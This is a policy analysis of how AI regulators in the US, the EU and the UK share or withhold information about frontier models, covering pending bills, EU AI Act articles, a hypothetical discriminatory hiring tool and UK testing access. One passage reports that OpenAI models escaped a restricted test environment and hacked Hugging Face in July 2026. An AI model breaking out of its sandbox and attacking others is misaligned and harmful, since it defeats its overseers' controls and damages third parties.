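Three proposals in Congress would give the government firmer powers. None was law in early December 2026, when the news site Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Their differences would affect what the regulator knows and how willing it would be to share that information.

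The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would learn things that a company would never put in a report, and the company could not end the arrangement over another agency's use of a finding. In the example above, this would remove much of CAISI's reason for silence. But the draft would also make developers liable when their models act in unintended ways against other people. Injured people would then want the evaluators' notes for their lawsuits, and a developer that feared this might tell its evaluator as little as possible. A clause like the one that protects banks' privileged documents would reduce that fear.

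The MONITOR Act would require the regulator to approve an advanced model before its release. This would give the regulator strong reasons to gather information, but also a reason to withhold it after approving a model, because another agency's examination could show that the approval was wrong. The Office of Thrift Supervision was in much the same position after it rated Washington Mutual a 2. A duty to share the evidence behind each approval would therefore matter more under this bill than under the others.

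Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Its regulator would therefore have less of its own judgement at stake when the NSA or CISA asked to see an evaluation, and might share it more readily. But the regulator would also find it harder to explain what a poor result meant, because there would be no binding standard to judge the model against.

Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department would place it in the same department as CAISI and the export-control office, but the NSA, CISA and the Energy Department's laboratories would remain outside. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to report incidents to California and New York. An effective sharing clause would have to name the bodies that must receive a serious finding, set a deadline and preserve the developer's legal protections after the finding is shared.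 If the clause only permitted sharing, the regulator could still make the choice that CAISI made in the example.

Another proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would impose a more definite duty by requiring the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. That would make it harder to conceal a report, but the people who protect the power grid would still have to learn about it from someone else.

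### Whether a small field shares more easily

AI overseers may share information more readily than the intelligence agencies did before 2001, because there are few frontier developers and few officials who understand their models. According to Transformer, the officials involved when the White House first discussed Mythos in the spring included Treasury Secretary Bessent, the commerce secretary, the National Cyber Director and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls. Officials who meet often can ask each other questions without a formal request and expect favours in return for their help, as players in the laboratory did when they kept the same partner.

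Joint testing could be even more effective. In 2024 CAISI's predecessor set up a task force with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and its laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security to test AI models for national security risks. If an NSA analyst and a CAISI evaluator together watch a model break into a simulated power company, neither can keep the result from the other. The June order also requires several agencies to design the classified test together, so they should at least agree on what a result means.

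This is a good reason not to assume that the AI overseers will repeat the history of the FBI and the CIA. However, close working relations did not protect the FDIC. The Office of Thrift Supervision routinely borrowed FDIC staff until the FDIC lost its role at Washington Mutual. CAISI's position has also weakened, and it has lost its director twice in a year, which makes it hard to keep up personal relationships. Joint testing helps only the agencies that take part, and in April CISA did not have the model.

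CAISI also relies on only a few frontier developers for information, and if it leaked one developer's secrets, all the others would soon know. A bank regulator that leaked one bank's file would still have thousands of other banks to examine, many of which might never hear of the leak.

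## Incentives among European and international AI overseers

The European Union sets by law much of what the United States leaves to voluntary agreements. Its AI Act of 2024 specifies which authority receives a report about an AI system, whom that authority must tell and often how quickly. The authorities are too new to have a record of refusals like the one at Washington Mutual, so most of the European evidence comes from the legal text, which shows where an authority could withhold information but not how often this happens.

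### Who supervises what

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Each member state must also name a market surveillance authority, which mainly supervises systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. When the police, border agencies or courts use such systems, *Article 74* requires that authority to be the data protection authority or an equally independent body. Financial supervisors normally oversee the AI that banks use in their services. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, do not supervise AI systems under the Act but may obtain documents they need for their work.

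The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. The AI Office alone now supervises most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and any system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. A Portuguese authority can therefore supervise a hiring tool that a small firm builds on OpenAI's model, but not one that OpenAI builds itself.

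### Consultation without a veto

Article 78 requires all these authorities to protect trade secrets, investigations and national security. They may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it. Recital 167 gives the purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. An authority risks less by sharing a company's secrets if the recipient must also protect them.

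Under the EU's AI Act, an authority that receives confidential information from another must consult the originating authority before disclosing it further. It does not need that authority's consent, so the rule is weaker than originator control. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, requires the originating authority's "prior agreement", in the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The AI Act's sentence on consultation is also ambiguous, because it goes on to mention police and border agencies in a way that might limit the duty to cases involving them.

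Article 78 does not override other duties to exchange information or issue warnings, so an authority cannot cite general confidentiality to avoid a notification the Act requires. Police data is the main exception. When authorities exchange confidential information, they leave out operational details that could jeopardise a criminal case. If a police force develops a high-risk system itself, the technical documents stay on its premises, and only the supervising authority's security-cleared staff may read or copy them.

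The company does have a veto in one situation. The Commission enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendments, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, so both laws apply to it. The officials who enforce the Digital Services Act may ask the AI Office for its opinion of ChatGPT's risks, but they apparently need OpenAI's agreement to use the evidence behind that opinion.

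This undercuts an earlier assurance, in slides the Council of the EU published on the original proposal, that because one institution would enforce both laws, "cooperation is ensured". According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface considers the divide between the two teams the main remaining gap and wants them to connect their risk assessments. The rule may protect companies from having to give one set of officials evidence for another's case, but it gives the company under investigation control over a transfer between two offices of the same institution.

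### A new intermediary for rights bodies

The amendments also changed how an equality commission gets documents. The European Commission's text of the original *Article 77* let an equality commission request any documentation the Act required for certain high-risk systems, as long as it informed the market surveillance authority. This implied that it could ask the company directly. The equality commission must now ask the authority, which has to provide access "without undue delay" and get the documents from the company if necessary.

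The change lets the commission ask for information as well as documents, and no longer limits it to certain high-risk systems. The commission also keeps any power that other laws give it to question companies. But the change also gives the market surveillance authority a new opportunity to withhold information. The authority could dispute whether the commission needs a document, or take weeks to decide. If it had approved of the company's conduct, it might not welcome a second opinion, much as the Office of Thrift Supervision resented the FDIC's examiners.

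### What applies now

The amendments postponed only part of the Act. The dates below come mainly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality (Article 78) | August 2025 |
| Incident reports by makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risks" (Article 55) | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
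| Rights bodies' access to documents (Article 77) | August 2026 |
| Incident reports on high-risk systems (Article 73) | August 2026 on paper |
| Rules that define high-risk systems | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The last two rows conflict. A company must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until the end of 2027. Until then, a company can argue that it has nothing to report, so authorities will have few incidents to share with each other.

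The exception is that makers of the riskiest general-purpose models must notify the AI Office and national authorities of serious incidents, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. This duty has limits. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The New York Times, which Uuk summarises, found it unclear whether the Act covered the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident. The definition also requires actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a failed attack would not usually count.

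### A hiring tool fails in Portugal

Suppose that in 2028 a Spanish company sells hiring software to employers in Portugal and Germany. The company built the software on another firm's general-purpose model. A Portuguese employer discovers that the software gives lower scores to women who have taken maternity leave, which breaks EU equality law and so counts as a serious incident.

The European Commission's text of *Article 73* requires the company to report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred, which here is Portugal. The information then has to pass through several hands:

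| Step | Time limit | Lawful room to delay or narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports to the Portuguese authority | 15 days after learning of the incident | The first report may be incomplete, and Article 73 sets no deadline for the full one |
| Portuguese authority informs the equality commission | None stated | The authority may describe the incident without sending the company's report |
| Portuguese authority notifies the Commission | Immediately | The notice may come before anyone knows the cause |
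| Equality commission requests the company's documents | "Without undue delay" | The authority may question whether the commission needs them |
| Portuguese authority asks the AI Office about the underlying model | 30 days | The AI Office sends what it "considers to be relevant" |
| German authority wants to disclose Portugal's confidential findings | None stated | It must consult Portugal first, which takes time |

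The deadline would fall to two days if the Portuguese case were a "widespread infringement", broadly one that harms people in several countries. The company therefore has a reason to treat it as isolated until it has checked its German customers.

When Portugal notifies the Commission that a hiring tool discriminated against women in Lisbon, Germany should hear about it too, because EU product law requires such notices to go through an alert system that all member states can read. But the notice may not tell German regulators what to look for. They would learn much more from a finding that the software marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which Portugal may need months to establish.

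The request to the AI Office gives the Office the most discretion. Article 75 allows this request only after the Portuguese authority has tried and failed to get the information itself. The AI Office then decides what is relevant, but its officials don't know the case as well as the Portuguese investigators do, so they could leave out something important without intending to.

If the company had also built the underlying model, it would report to the AI Office instead, which would then have to send "the relevant information" promptly to the authority in Spain, the company's home country. The amended article does not require the AI Office to tell Portugal, where the women lost their chance of a job. The AI Office would still have to inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights, but the Portuguese market surveillance authority might have to rely on Spain, the employer or the AI Office's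 goodwill for the information.

If the Portuguese authority suspected a violation, it could ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office would have up to four months to either decide to use its powers or explain why it would not. If it did investigate, its progress reports to Portugal would leave out confidential information.

These gaps matter because the European Commission wants incident reports to work as an "early warning system" (*Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, 2025). One complaint in each of nine countries could look like nine isolated mistakes until somebody compares them. The AI Office is well placed to compare them because it receives reports directly as well as national notifications, whereas national authorities can do so only with what others send them.

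### Authorities that do not exist yet

Agencies also cannot share information with a counterpart that has not been named. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. Almost a year later, Austria had still not done so, according to a press release by the Grüne (2026), the opposition Green party. Their spokesman, Süleyman Zorba, complained of a year wasted on quarrels over who should be responsible. That would make the delay a turf fight, but the accusation comes from a political opponent. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not named its national supervisor by 6 August 2026 either.

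EU lawmakers cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason to postpone the high-risk rules. The Commission was also late, publishing its draft guidance on incident reports in September 2025, after the Act's August deadline for the final version.

The AI Office has the power to demand access to the most capable models, but few people to use it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when that power took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A slow answer to a national authority might therefore be due to a backlog rather than a decision to withhold information. There are also signs of cooperation. The European AI Board, where member states meet, had recent incidents and cooperation on market surveillance on its agenda in September 2026, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026).

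### Britain's access to American models

The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The agreements have given it access to some models before release, so it can look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards while the developer can still fix them. Most of the detailed terms are unpublished, including those on what the institute may tell other governments. In 2026 the institute learned that it could easily lose this access.

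In June, after Washington barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, the British government lobbied for an exemption, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI safety testing institute. The model was Mythos 5.1, and this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

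About two weeks later it emerged that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British tested them. The explanation quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) was "Because they're American companies". It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). By 11 October the White House had reversed its decision to block the British tests, according to Telegraph reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

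This is the best-documented case of one government restricting what another's AI overseer could learn. The White House could influence the companies that held the models, though it did not hold them itself. The quick reversal suggests that there was no firm legal bar. The motive is less clear. American officials may have wanted to find any dangerous capability before a foreign government did, which would be a national security reason. They may also have wanted to establish that Washington comes first, which is closer to protecting turf. The White House's request does not necessarily explain Anthropic's first refusal, which became public two weeks earlier.

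### What the institutes have shared

In November 2024 the United States launched an international network of AI institutes with eight other countries and the EU. For their first joint test, members ran the same questions on Llama 3.1, a model Meta had already released for anyone to download. They wanted to know why institutes testing the same model might get different scores. Later exercises covered AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and safeguards in several languages.

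These tests let the institutes compare their methods, and an institute that learns a better way to test a model loses nothing by sharing it. But the tests are weak evidence that the institutes would share a dangerous finding about an unreleased model, because testing a downloadable model doesn't require secret access that a developer could withdraw.

The American and British institutes went further in late 2024 by jointly testing a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and publishing reports on both. Both developers had agreed to this, which shows that company confidentiality need not prevent cooperation, but the companies decided who could take part. Kenya's representatives, for example, had no comparable access that they could offer or withdraw.

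The British institute could find it hard to share a finding from such a test with the EU. If it told the AI Office about a dangerous capability, the AI Office might open an investigation or demand changes once the model went on sale in Europe. The institute therefore has the same reason to stay silent as CAISI has with the American export-control office. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Such agreements reassure the Commission about what it sends to Britain, but they don't protect the institute's relationship with the developer.

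National security also limits sharing. The AI Act leaves member states' national security powers untouched and does not cover AI used exclusively for military or intelligence purposes. If the French intelligence services found a dangerous ability in a model they used, the Act would not clearly oblige them to tell the AI Office.

### How borders change the incentives

Rivalry for a superior's attention should be weaker between agencies in different countries. The Portuguese and German authorities report to different governments, and neither loses influence at home if the other solves a case. Rivalry is more likely between national authorities and the AI Office, which has just taken over some of the most prominent cases. No published source shows a national authority withholding information out of rivalry.

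Differences in national interest should matter more. A Spanish authority may hesitate to send Germany evidence that would shut a Spanish company out of its largest market. In the model of bank supervisors in different countries, such differences are enough to make reports vague, even without rivalry. The AI Office could reduce the problem because it works for the whole EU. However, the Spanish case is an inference, and the AI Office's record is too short to test it.

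The published evidence for national security as a barrier is stronger, because the White House restricted British access and then restored it. No higher authority could settle the matter between the two governments. Inside the EU, the Commission can take a member state that ignores a duty to share to court, but this is slow and works only if someone notices the breach.

Fear of blame may also discourage officials from sharing information more strongly across borders than within one country. Officials who leak a company's secrets abroad will answer for it at home, but if they fail to warn another country, they will mostly have harmed people who cannot vote in their country and whose parliament cannot summon them to explain.
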